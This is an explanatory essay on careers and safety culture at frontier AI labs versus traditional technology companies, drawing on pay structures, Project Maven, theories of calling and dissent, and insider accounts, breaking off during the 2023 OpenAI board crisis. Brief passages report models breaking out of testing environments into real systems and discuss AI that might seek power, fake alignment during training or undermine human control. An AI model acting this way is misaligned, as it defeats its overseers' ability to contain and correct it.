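# Careers in frontier AI labs compared with traditional technology companies, and their effect on organisational culture

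## How technology careers usually work, and the ideas used to study them

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains artificial intelligence models that are among the most capable available. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which is a division of Google. Many people at these labs think the technology could transform the world or endanger it, and some of them earn more than technology workers ever have. This combination of belief and high pay has started an argument about safety. Some people argue that the best protection is a lab full of people who take the danger seriously, while others argue that people who have devoted their working lives to a great purpose will be the last to notice that it is going wrong.

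It is hard to take a side without knowing what is normal in the wider technology industry. The norm here is a job at a traditional technology company, meaning an established employer such as Google, Apple, Microsoft or Meta, excluding its frontier AI unit.

### The ordinary technology job

Large technology companies assign engineers a level when they join. At Google, a new graduate usually starts at level 3 and a senior engineer is at level 5, with fewer people at each level above that. The level determines the engineer's salary range, the size of their share grant and the scope of their work. Engineers seeking promotion collect evidence of what they have finished and what difference it made, colleagues write reviews, and managers or a committee decide. Those who don't want to manage others can climb a parallel technical ladder. The system favours work that shipped, so a project that was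 stopped makes a weak case for promotion, even if there were excellent reasons to stop it.

Pay comes as salary, usually a bonus, and shares. The shares vest, meaning the employee gradually comes to own them, typically over four years. Suppose a company grants a new engineer shares worth $400,000, with a quarter vesting after twelve months and the rest in equal quarterly portions. An engineer who leaves after eleven months gets none of them, while one who leaves after eighteen months keeps $150,000 worth and forfeits the other $250,000. Most large companies add new grants each year, so the unvested balance rarely falls to zero. If the share price doubles, so does the value of the shares an employee would forfeit by leaving. Employees of a publicly traded company can sell vested shares at once. At a private company, they have to wait for a stock market listing or a tender offer, an arranged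 sale in which investors buy shares from employees.

Most American employment is also "at will", meaning that either side may end it at any time without giving a reason, so long as the real reason is not an unlawful one such as discrimination. Employees who criticise their employer in public may therefore risk dismissal.

Technology workers change employers often, and California law makes this easier. Elsewhere, an employer can often hold a departing worker to a non-compete, a promise not to join a rival for a set time. The California Business and Professions Code's *Section 16600* (2024) voids a contract to the extent that it keeps anyone out of a lawful line of work, with a few exceptions. The ban dates from 1872, according to the law firm WSGR's *California Extends Prohibition on Noncompete Agreements* (2024). Employers kept putting the clauses into contracts, presumably because workers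 who don't know a clause is void will obey it. Lawmakers complained of this practice in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 699* (2023), which made void non-competes unenforceable wherever the employee signed them and gave workers a right to sue. Since 2024 it has also been unlawful to include one in an employment contract.

California law voids almost all non-compete agreements, so a researcher in San Francisco can resign from one company and start at its closest competitor the next week. Such moves date back to at least 1957, when eight employees left Shockley Semiconductor to found Fairchild Semiconductor. The ban on taking trade secrets and the loss of unvested equity still discourage people from leaving. English courts, however, will enforce a non-compete if they find it reasonable, which matters for Google DeepMind because it began in London.

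### How a frontier lab differs

Which companies count as frontier labs depends on which are near the forefront of AI at the time. In early 2025, a venture capitalist writing in Brookings' *Researchers United?* listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Databricks and xAI, along with groups inside Google, Microsoft and Meta.

The independent labs were small until recently. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, counted 300 people at Anthropic and 770 at OpenAI in 2023, up from 85 and 375 early that year. OpenAI had about 4,500 by March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in Mint's *AI boom?*. Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to the company's registration filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped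 $6.6 Million* (2026). Even if nobody had left, more than four in five of its employees had been there for less than two years. Most of the staff therefore learned the company's culture recently, many of them from colleagues who were nearly as new.

The work differs too. A product engineer at an ordinary internet company usually knows what a feature should do. The engineer builds it, shows it to a small share of users, and withdraws it if the numbers look bad. A mistake in training a frontier model is harder to undo. Researchers run many small experiments, guess which results will still hold at a far larger scale, and then commit a huge cluster of chips to one long run. The Brookings essay put the cost of training a single model at hundreds of millions of dollars, or even billions. It compared lab staff to scientists and other technology workers to skilled craftspeople. Much of what the labs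 pay for is judgement about which experiment should get the chips.

Chips are the scarce resource. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, nearly three times the $3.2 billion it spent on personnel. Whoever allocates computing power therefore decides, in practice, whose ideas get properly tested. This applies equally to safety research, because teams need time on large machines to test large models.

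The venture capitalist drew a hopeful conclusion from the scarcity of skilled people. If a lab cannot replace its researchers, it has to listen to them, so the staff are society's "first line of defense and its last". An experienced technologist had told the venture capitalist that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, but that figure was hearsay and is now old. The argument has also dated. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that AI agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour, while people still set the priorities and judged the results (The Tribune, *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort*). That could make the remaining human judges more valuable, but it could also make everyone below them easier to do without. The venture capitalist also conceded that no single employee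 may be able to stop a release, because the company's leaders control the budget.

### Project Maven: a protest at a traditional company

The technology industry had idealism before the AI labs. Google's slogan was once "Don't Be Evil". In *What makes people say no to a $100 million job offer?* (MacLellan, 2025), the economist Ajay Agrawal remarks that Google, Meta and Microsoft all began with missions about improving the world and then had scandals; a younger company has a cleaner record. Employees of the older firms took the slogans seriously enough to hold their managers to them, most famously in 2018.

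In September 2017 Google won work, through an intermediary in Virginia, on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to help analysts interpret video from military drones. Journalists at Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the contract in March 2018. Employees then petitioned Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the project and adopt an enforceable policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". Fortune (2018), citing the New York Times, reported more than 3,000 signatures in April, while *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reported about 4,000. Google's parent company then had some 85,000 employees, so fewer than one in twenty signed. About a dozen employees resigned, and more than 1,000 academics backed the protesting employees in a letter of their own.

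The staff protest against Project Maven succeeded. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019 (The Intercept, 2018). Six days later Google published AI principles that ruled out building, among other things, weapons, and surveillance tools that violate international norms. In the same document, Google said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

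The protesters' victory over Maven is limited evidence of their influence, because conceding cost Google little. Executives had described Maven to staff as a $9 million contract. The Intercept found that the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year, but even that was less than 0.25% of Google's annual revenue, which exceeded $100 billion.

Their win also did not last. Google removed the weapons pledge from its website in February 2025. In 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, despite an open letter that gathered between 600 and 1,000 signatures. For *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) asked current and former staff what had changed. One of them, Laura Nolan (who shares the reporter's surname and had resigned over Maven), pointed to layoffs and to managers who had learned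 from 2018 and closed many of the internal mailing lists and the internal social network that employees had used to organise. A researcher at Google DeepMind added that many colleagues did not know about the new deal. To protest effectively, staff need conviction, a way to find each other, and an employer that does not want to lose them.

### Jobs, careers and callings

Wrzesniewski, McCauley and colleagues proposed in *Jobs, Careers, and Callings* (1997) that most people see their work as a job, a career or a calling. People who see it as a job work out of necessity, for the money. Those who see it as a career care most about advancement, and those who see it as a calling work because they find it fulfilling and useful to society. These categories can help explain why a well-paid engineer would resign over a contract that someone else at the company is working on.

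The researchers surveyed 196 employees at two workplaces, in occupations from clerical to professional. Respondents read a short portrait of each type and rated how closely it resembled them. Most had no trouble placing themselves. In one archived analysis of 135 respondents, in the World Database of Happiness' *Study Wrzesniewski et al. (1997)*, 44 saw their work as a job, 43 as a career and 48 as a calling. The split was about as even among 24 college administrative assistants, who did much the same work as one another. The study was small and relied on people's descriptions of themselves, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone at a frontier lab has a calling, or that nobody in Google's advertising department does.

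Bunderson and Thompson (2009), in *The call of the wild*, studied how a calling affects zookeepers. Zookeepers were a good group to study because money cannot explain why people choose the job. According to Longreads, the work is dirty, repetitive and badly paid, yet people volunteer for years and move across the country to get into it. Bunderson and Thompson first interviewed American zookeepers to develop hypotheses, then tested these with a survey of keepers at 157 zoos in the United States and Canada.

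The zookeepers described a sterner kind of calling than the 1997 version. It resembled the old Protestant idea of a vocation, a duty to do the work whether or not it is enjoyable. Bunderson and Thompson called it both "binding and ennobling". Keepers who felt called identified more strongly with their occupation and found more meaning in it. They were also more willing to give up pay, free time and comfort for it, and they held their zoo to a higher standard. This sense of calling, in which people do the work mainly because they think it matters morally, is the relevant one for the labs.

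The researchers found a persistent negative relationship between keepers' sense of calling and their salary. Thompson's explanation, in BYU News' *BYU researcher finds meaningful work often requires sacrifices*, is that managers may pay such people less because they know they will not quit. The data also fit other explanations. People with a calling may accept worse offers, or badly paid people may need a noble reason to have stayed. In each case, an employer can exploit the worker's sense of calling.

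The finding about zookeepers' low wages can still be relevant to frontier labs, which pay well, because salary was only one of the things that zookeepers gave up. A sense of duty can also lead employees to work evenings and weekends, and perhaps to put up with decisions they would not accept from a company selling advertisements.

### Leaving, speaking up and stopping

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives the standard account of how dissatisfied members of an organisation can respond. They can leave (exit) or try to change it from inside (voice), and the Maven protesters did both.

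Hirschman studied how leaving and complaining interact. Managers take a complaint more seriously when the person making it could leave. But if leaving is very easy, the people who care most about quality, and would have complained loudest, tend to leave first. California's law on non-competes makes this more likely by making it easier to leave. Loyalty slows these departures because loyal members stay and argue for longer.

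When an organisation can do great harm to the public, a worried insider can always reason that things would be worse if they left. That reason gets stronger as the organisation gets worse, so the insider keeps putting off resigning. Hirschman's example was American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but kept their posts. The description fits a company whose own staff think its product might be catastrophic better than it fits most workplaces.

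Voice is of little use if nobody listens, so safety culture also matters. Safety culture is the shared habits and expectations that determine whether people notice hazards, report them and can stop work because of them. The term came into wide use after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. It covers what people actually do when a deadline is close, even if that differs from the written procedures. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) lists warning signs from past disasters and argues that information technology companies have most of them. The signs include a rule of "no bad news", permanent rush, weak internal controls, and a belief that every human problem has a technical fix. The paper recommends that organisations reward their curmudgeons, the people who habitually find fault.

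The normalisation of deviance explains how decent people get used to danger. The idea comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* reconstructed how NASA came to launch the shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design assumed that hot gas would never damage them. When it did on early flights, engineers investigated, found that the seals had held with some margin, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. More damage followed on later flights. Each decision became the baseline for the next, so what had begun as an anomaly became a regular event handled with routine paperwork. On the eve of the launch, with very cold weather forecast, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued for a delay. They could not prove that the cold was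 dangerous, and their managers overruled them.

Vaughan's account is disturbing because the people involved mostly followed their own procedures and believed in what they were doing. Similarly, a team at an AI lab might shorten a safety test once to meet a release date, see nothing bad happen, and treat the shortened test as normal from then on.

### Two rival predictions

Put these ideas together and they point in opposite directions.

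The first prediction is that people with a calling are quicker to report danger. Thompson wrote that they "tend to view the organization through a moral lens", and when they disagree with managers they feel outrage where others would feel disappointment. They will give up money for the work, so financial threats should frighten them less. The venture capitalist at Brookings expected the same of lab staff.

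The second is that believers are more willing to excuse danger for the sake of the goal. Someone who thinks that a good outcome for humanity depends on their lab getting there first has a reason to forgive almost any shortcut, and Hirschman's reason never to leave. Mission screening, which means choosing candidates partly by whether they share the organisation's stated purpose, can make this worse. Jennifer Chatman, who studies organisational culture at Berkeley, told MacLellan that people who pick an employer for its culture perform better, stay longer and are more committed. Employers benefit from this, but the people involved in the Challenger launch were committed too. The Brookings essay was optimistic about lab workers, but urged them to resist hiring only "true believers", who would be less critical. Kroll and colleagues went further, arguing that the community most worried about existential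 risk from AI has settled on a narrow set of technical solutions and ignored safety science's findings about organisations. They are not neutral, because they reject that community's whole way of framing the problem, but their complaint could be right even if the worry about AI is justified.

Evidence about zookeepers cannot show which of the two predictions is right. A keeper's duty is to the animals, and anyone can see whether the zoo is neglecting them. At a lab, the company has usually written the mission itself, and the mission often includes both building the technology and making it safe. Staff who revolt because a board is slowing the company down are using their voice as much as staff who revolt because the company is going too fast, so loud protest is weak evidence for the first prediction. Better evidence is what they objected to, what they lost by objecting, and whether any work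 stopped.

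## Three insiders explain why they joined or left

People who have worked at a frontier lab often say it was unlike any other job in technology. Some mean that the work could decide the fate of humanity, while others mean that it was fast and reached an enormous number of people. Early employees of Google or Facebook could have said the latter too. The difference matters when reading an insider's account, because people can find a job thrilling without seeing it as a calling.

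### Calvin French-Owen at OpenAI

Calvin French-Owen co-founded Segment, a business software company, before he joined OpenAI in May 2024. He left in June 2025 and published *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) three weeks later. During his year there, the staff grew from just over 1,000 to more than 3,000, so by the end he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues. Nearly all the leaders were doing very different jobs than they had two or three years earlier. French-Owen thought this alone explained about 70% of senior departures, which outsiders tend to read as drama.

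He joined to learn how researchers train models and where the technology was heading, to work with very good people, and to launch a great product. An ambitious engineer might give the same reasons for joining any exciting company. He also said it is hard to imagine building anything with more impact than artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The size of the project clearly attracted him, but he did not describe feeling a duty to be there.

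He was struck mostly by the unusual way research worked. When he arrived and asked about the plan for the next quarter, colleagues told him there wasn't one, though OpenAI has since adopted one. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and others joined if the idea looked promising. The head of the Codex project told him to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive". Managers mostly got research done by making a researcher curious about a problem. Leaders had risen by having good ideas and carrying them out, and skill at presentations or office politics mattered less than elsewhere.

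This freedom has a drawback. French-Owen noticed that if researchers considered a problem boring or already solved, probably nobody would work on it. Much necessary safety work is boring, such as rerunning tests on a model that passed last time or reading through records in which nothing has gone wrong. A lab that lets researchers follow their curiosity needs to find people who are interested in this work or order someone to do it.

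The secrecy was also new to him. He couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on, and OpenAI restricted access to some of its workspaces on Slack, the chat program staff used for almost everything. Yet he regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company told its staff. Restricted workspaces protect trade secrets, but they also mean that fewer employees can notice a hazard in somebody else's project.

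Much else about OpenAI reminded French-Owen of early Meta, where many of OpenAI's engineers had worked. Both companies had a hit consumer app, immature computer systems and a desire to move very quickly. Different teams at OpenAI had written half a dozen versions of the same basic tools, and the shared code broke more often than he expected. These problems are common at internet companies that have grown too fast, and French-Owen thought so too.

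About 17 people built the first version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in seven weeks. A coding agent is a program that takes a programming task, works on it alone and returns finished code. French-Owen came back early from paternity leave to help. Most nights he worked until eleven or midnight, then got up with a newborn at 5:30 and went back to the office at seven. He also worked most weekends. He had not worked so hard in nearly a decade, and he called the launch one of the highlights of his career.

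Long hours at a lab are poor evidence that its staff have a calling, because people can work them for other reasons. Bunderson and Thompson's zookeepers gave up their free time out of duty, whereas French-Owen went without sleep because he loved launching things and felt that every week mattered in competing with rivals.

He found more people working on safety than OpenAI's online critics suggest. Most of the work he saw concerned "practical" risks such as hate speech, self-harm, help with biological weapons, and prompt injection, in which hidden text tricks a model into ignoring its instructions. He saw less work on "theoretical" risks, such as a model that seeks power or an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems faster and faster. Roughly, the practical risks come from people misusing a model, and the theoretical ones come from what the model itself might do.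 The distinction isn't about scale, since a biological weapon could kill millions.

French-Owen had reasons to write kindly about OpenAI. He thanked dozens of colleagues, said he might return for the work, and left because he found it hard to go from founder to employee, not because of a dispute over safety. He also worked on products, and warned that the research, product and sales teams had very different outlooks. His account is good evidence of what it was like to launch a product at OpenAI in 2025, but weaker evidence of what the researchers who trained its models believed.

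### Joe Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*. He spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, where he wrote about whether AI systems might seek power, or pretend to share their makers' aims during training. In November 2025 he left to help Anthropic write the document it calls a constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should think and behave.

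In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith estimated a double-digit percentage chance that the technology his new employer was building would destroy humanity's entire future. He thought Anthropic itself had a serious chance of causing such a disaster or playing an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face this directly. He also believed that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that a wiser world would forbid all of them, including Anthropic, from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with present knowledge.

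He also did not think anybody had an adequate plan. He had spent much of the previous year writing out the most promising one he could find, and it depended on either getting lucky or getting AI to solve the problem. Luck would mean that people can control superintelligent systems without first making big scientific advances. Otherwise, researchers would have to rely on less powerful AI systems to make those advances quickly. The work of these systems would become harder and harder for people to check, and the systems might be trying to undermine human control.

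Carlsmith's first reason for joining was that a company at the frontier can do some useful work better than outsiders can. Its staff can study the most capable models, publish examples of alarming behaviour, set better standards for the industry and give governments credible warnings. He expected Anthropic to do more of this than its competitors, and judged that the benefit outweighed its contribution to the race. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. But he admitted that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's employees would otherwise be doing, and that he was less sure of his conclusion than he would like.

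Carlsmith also thought that working at the company could be right even if his view of it was wrong. An employee usually strengthens whatever an organisation is already doing, which is a good reason to avoid harmful organisations, but one person's work can have the opposite effect. He named Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, safety researchers at Anthropic, as people whose work there seemed right to him.

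One objection to Carlsmith's job is that the worst danger may come from models that disobey their constitution, which a better constitution would do little to prevent. The hard part is building a model that obeys an instruction such as "do not take over the world". Carlsmith gave this objection some weight, but replied that even an obedient model could do terrible harm if people gave it badly chosen instructions, that some cases fall unclearly between obedience and defiance, and that the constitution's wording affects other dangers, such as misuse by people seeking power. He also wanted to see up close what he had written about for years, which is similar to French-Owen's first reason for joining OpenAI.

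Carlsmith accepted several of the general objections to working at a lab. Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who worry about AI safety, which could encourage groupthink and make that community slower to criticise the company. He said he was mostly "biting the bullet" on this. He also expected his colleagues' opinions to affect his own, and hoped to limit this by staying in touch with people who disagreed.

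Before joining, he negotiated terms to protect his freedom to speak. Anthropic would have to approve anything he published about his work there, but he could write about everything else, including AI, as long as he made clear that he spoke for himself. If he could not write what he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. In Hirschman's terms, he secured his voice and planned for a possible exit before he joined. Someone with a public reputation and other good options can do this much more easily than a new graduate.

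Carlsmith acknowledged that shares can make an employee reluctant to push for anything that would hurt the company commercially, and said he would try to arrange his life so that he could afford to leave. When readers pressed him on this, he replied that he would accept the shares for now and might give them up later. He wanted the money partly to donate, but also for security, freedom and family. His candid answer suggests that lab staff often can't be divided into idealists and earners, because the same person can be both.

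### The argument over joining

One reader told Carlsmith that his essay fully justified turning the job down. Another replied that Carlsmith weighed the objections differently. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours says in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that lab work is an important option for people who want to reduce catastrophic risks and has great potential for career growth, but that its impact is hard to assess.

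Opponents of joining are much less cautious. They point out that a frontier lab's main product is a more capable model. Safety researchers make that model more reliable, customers pay more for a reliable model, and the money buys chips for the next one. The researchers' presence also reassures people who might otherwise demand that the lab stop. If nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence, everything that brings it closer leaves less time for the people trying to find out.

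The opponents also argue that a newcomer can't expect to change this from inside, because senior people make the large decisions and the most reckless competitor sets the pace. Meanwhile, the newcomer's salary, friendships and daily conversations all encourage them to adopt the lab's point of view. A lab should be judged by whether its leaders would notice that their safety methods were failing and then stop, and the opponents think every major lab fails this test.

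Defenders of joining reply that somebody has to apply safety research to the real models. Outsiders could devise an excellent method that the lab never uses because nobody there understands it or cares. Defenders also find opponents too fatalistic, because if all of humanity is at stake, even a tiny improvement in one lab's odds would be worth a whole career.

The disagreement is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 20%, and one researcher's safety work at a lab would by itself raise it to 20.1%. The same work also helps the lab sell its models and move faster, which leaves everyone less time to prepare. If the lost time lowers the chance by 0.05 percentage points, the researcher has done good on balance, but if it lowers the chance by 0.2 points, the researcher has made things worse. Nobody can measure either effect, so people rely on their general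 view of whether labs can make AI safe.

Carlsmith supports global restraint, but he rejects the idea that people worried about AI should only work on slowing it down. He thinks a pause is valuable largely because it gives people time for safety research, which somebody then has to do. He also thinks lab employees can help bring about restraint by sharing evidence of danger that governments will believe.

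The defenders have the stronger argument for some jobs. Someone who studies how models deceive people adds less to the race than someone who makes the next model bigger and more capable. But the opponents' question about stopping is a good one, and Carlsmith had no comfortable answer to it. He thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race unilaterally, and he wished he were more confident that it would. He was wary of any argument for joining that relied on the company making crippling commercial sacrifices. A reader asked what conditions would justify dropping out, but the essay gave no threshold.

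In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, also reported that OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. The labs could evidently stop a particular activity after an alarming incident, but stopping the AI race would be a much larger step.

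### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, so he could not justify his job as safety work. On 8 September 2026 he resigned with a thread on X, writing that neither company was acting responsibly. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the thread.

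He thought OpenAI and Anthropic were irresponsible in different ways. He said many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic, in his view, understand the stakes well but believe that no one else will act responsibly, so they have to get there first despite the risk.

Both parts of Coxon's account have some support. French-Owen, who had worked in a different part of OpenAI, also saw relatively little attention to the risks Coxon had in mind. Carlsmith had written that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else will build it anyway. Coxon heard the same reasoning at Anthropic, though he had been there for only four months.

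Coxon said many people in the industry had begun to call the approach to self-improving AI "crunchtime" and "endgame", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Revkin quoted. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* (2026) reports that he told WIRED his Anthropic colleagues had called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". In software, crunch time is the last weeks before a deadline, when teams work late and drop whatever they can, and in chess, the endgame is the stage when few pieces are left. People who use these terms have mostly stopped asking whether to take part in the work at all.

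Coxon called it a "hubristic gamble" for a private company to accept the race and enter the endgame. He wanted labs to agree on a slower pace, perhaps with a temporary ban on making models more capable. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify continuing.

He is easier to believe because he gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving. Employees have to stay six months before any of their shares vest, he told Axios, and he left two months short of that. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI, where he held shares, but a general slowdown in AI would presumably hurt their value too, so it's hard to see how he expected to profit.

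Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared that it would, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners. He acknowledged, as Gizmodo noted, that he wasn't revealing any secrets, and he told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. His evidence concerns what people inside the labs believe and how they talk to one another, and it does not show that anyone broke a rule.

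Coxon's thread passed 100 million views within days. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compared this with 6.1 million for a very similar message from Jan Leike, who had resigned from OpenAI in 2024. He attributed the difference largely to timing, since the public had turned against data centres in the meantime, and rightly warned that view counts are not evidence of whether a claim is true.

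The response from Coxon's colleagues is better evidence. Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* (2026) reports that he considered the risk from present models low. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

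Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He thought developers carried on because of commercial incentives and because they believed less responsible competitors would otherwise win. Marks had signed the July 2026 letter asking for ways to slow AI development, and said he stayed because he hoped his research would make extinction less likely.

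Senior employees were therefore willing to say openly that their employer had no plan for its most dangerous product, while the company was preparing to go public. Few traditional technology companies would welcome such statements, and they are evidence for the prediction that people who see their work as a calling speak up. Anthropic had issued no corporate response when TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) appeared.

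But these people also stayed, for the reason Hirschman would have expected. Coxon, Carlsmith, Hubinger and Marks largely agree about the danger and the lack of a plan. Coxon decided he couldn't be part of it, while the others decided they were needed. An outsider who knows that a lab's employees take the risk seriously can therefore infer very little about what they will do when it grows.

### What 25 researchers told interviewers

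Three people are a small sample, and people who publish essays about their careers are unusual. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) provides a broader check, based on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. The interviews covered how AI might automate AI research, what could go wrong, and how colleagues talked about it.

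The researchers found a clear divide between labs and universities. Every participant from a frontier company had considered the possibility that AI will improve itself, and said it came up regularly at work. One said that leaders raised the worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Academics had often given the idea little thought, or felt it was risky to mention. A doctoral student said that a person who brought it up might look like "a bit of a crackpot".

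The two groups partly agreed. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly. The academics were more doubtful that growth would be explosive and more likely to think it would first require a conceptual breakthrough. Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path through steady improvement, though one thought the change would be gradual and was already under way.

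One explanation for the divide is that lab staff have better evidence. A former lab researcher described watching progress first-hand for years while successive arguments that it would stop proved false. Later events partly support this explanation. A year after the interviews, OpenAI reported more agent labour than human labour in its research organisation, so lab staff who expected AI to take over much of the work had some basis for that view.

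Selection is another explanation. Participants at the labs said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them, so labs would contain more believers even if nobody changed their mind after arriving. A lab can strengthen the effect through hiring, as Anthropic does with an interview about values. Once a company is full of believers, they hear the same view from their colleagues and can easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

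The more sceptical participants pointed to money. They argued that labs gain by exaggerating what their systems can do because they have to satisfy investors, who reward promise, whereas academics have to satisfy reviewers, who reward criticism. As an example of an insider's overconfidence, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport recalled in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (2026) that he had heard in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away.

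This is a fair warning about forecasts, but it doesn't explain why Coxon gave up shares and said that executives tone down their fears in public. A company can appeal to investors by exaggerating what its products can do while playing down how frightened its staff are. People outside the labs worry too. Nolan cited a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad.

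The interview study can't show how much of the divide comes from evidence, selection or money. If lab salaries produced the belief, people who left should lose it, but the study includes only four former lab researchers, and their views on the path ahead were mixed.

The study has other weaknesses. The researchers invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed. They found some by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and others through personal contacts, including some from an AI safety training programme. The academics in the sample had therefore probably thought about the subject more than most, so the real divide may be wider. One researcher devised the categories for sorting the answers, and the team used Claude to classify participants' positions for its charts. The study is a good guide to the reasons people give, but it doesn't reliably show how common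 each view is.

### The belief that time is short

Field and colleagues also found worries about people losing their jobs or their relevance in six of the 25 transcripts, a fear that people in most technology jobs have only recently begun to share. A professor predicted that self-improving AI would leave companies needing fewer researchers: "You become irrelevant." The professor also expected companies to remove people from the research process by any means available once they became the bottleneck.

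If human expertise will soon lose its value, an engineer has limited time to sell it. Someone who expects thirty more years of good pay gives up about 3% of it by waiting a year to join a lab, while someone who expects only three more years gives up a third. Believing that time is short therefore makes an enormous offer today look even better and a slow, secure career at a traditional company look like a poor choice.

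The same reasoning applies to idealists, who want influence rather than money. If the next two years are critical for humanity, a person who spends one of them at a university or a foundation misses half of the critical period. Carlsmith did not give this as his reason for joining Anthropic, but it would strengthen the case he did make. A lab's recruiter can therefore urge people who want to save the world and people who want to retire early to join now for much the same reason, that the opportunity may not last.

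The evidence that people choose jobs this way is thin. The interviewees raised lost relevance as a risk of automation, and the professor who put it most bluntly did not work at a lab. But if the belief is common, it would be bad for safety culture. A three-month delay to investigate a strange test result matters little in a thirty-year career, but it is an eighth of the time left for somebody who thinks only two years remain. Resigning also looks worse to them, because they may never get another chance to influence anything.

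Coxon believed the deadline was close and drew the opposite conclusion. He told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. In his resignation thread, he asked researchers still at the labs whether they would keep working because "it's happening anyway", or use the time they had left to call for different conditions.

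## OpenAI, 2023–2024: the staff letter for Sam Altman and the exit agreements

The largest collective protest by staff at a frontier lab came in November 2023, when almost everyone at OpenAI threatened to resign. They wanted the company to reinstate its dismissed chief executive, Sam Altman, not to slow down, and he returned within five days. Six months later, journalists discovered that people leaving OpenAI had been signing exit agreements that barred them from criticising it.

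### Five days in November

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company, with a cap on investors' returns, to raise money for its rising research costs. The non-profit's board kept control of the company and was responsible for putting the mission ahead of profit. The independent directors held no shares in the company.

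On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. They wrote in that day's announcement (OpenAI, 2023) that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman, and he quit the same day. By the next morning, a group at Altman's house was designing a backup company called Phoenix, according to the summary of Brockman's interview in Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*.

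Altman and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, spent the weekend trying to reverse the decision. Microsoft had invested more than $10 billion in OpenAI. Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad* reproduces text messages, later used as evidence in a lawsuit, that show how the talks failed and how the staff letter developed. On Sunday evening Murati told Altman that the directors wanted Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as chief executive. Altman asked whether the team should send the board a letter. Murati thought it would be useless because "they don't care if everyone quits". Around midnight Altman suggested "a petition of everyone saying they will quit and join" his new venture.

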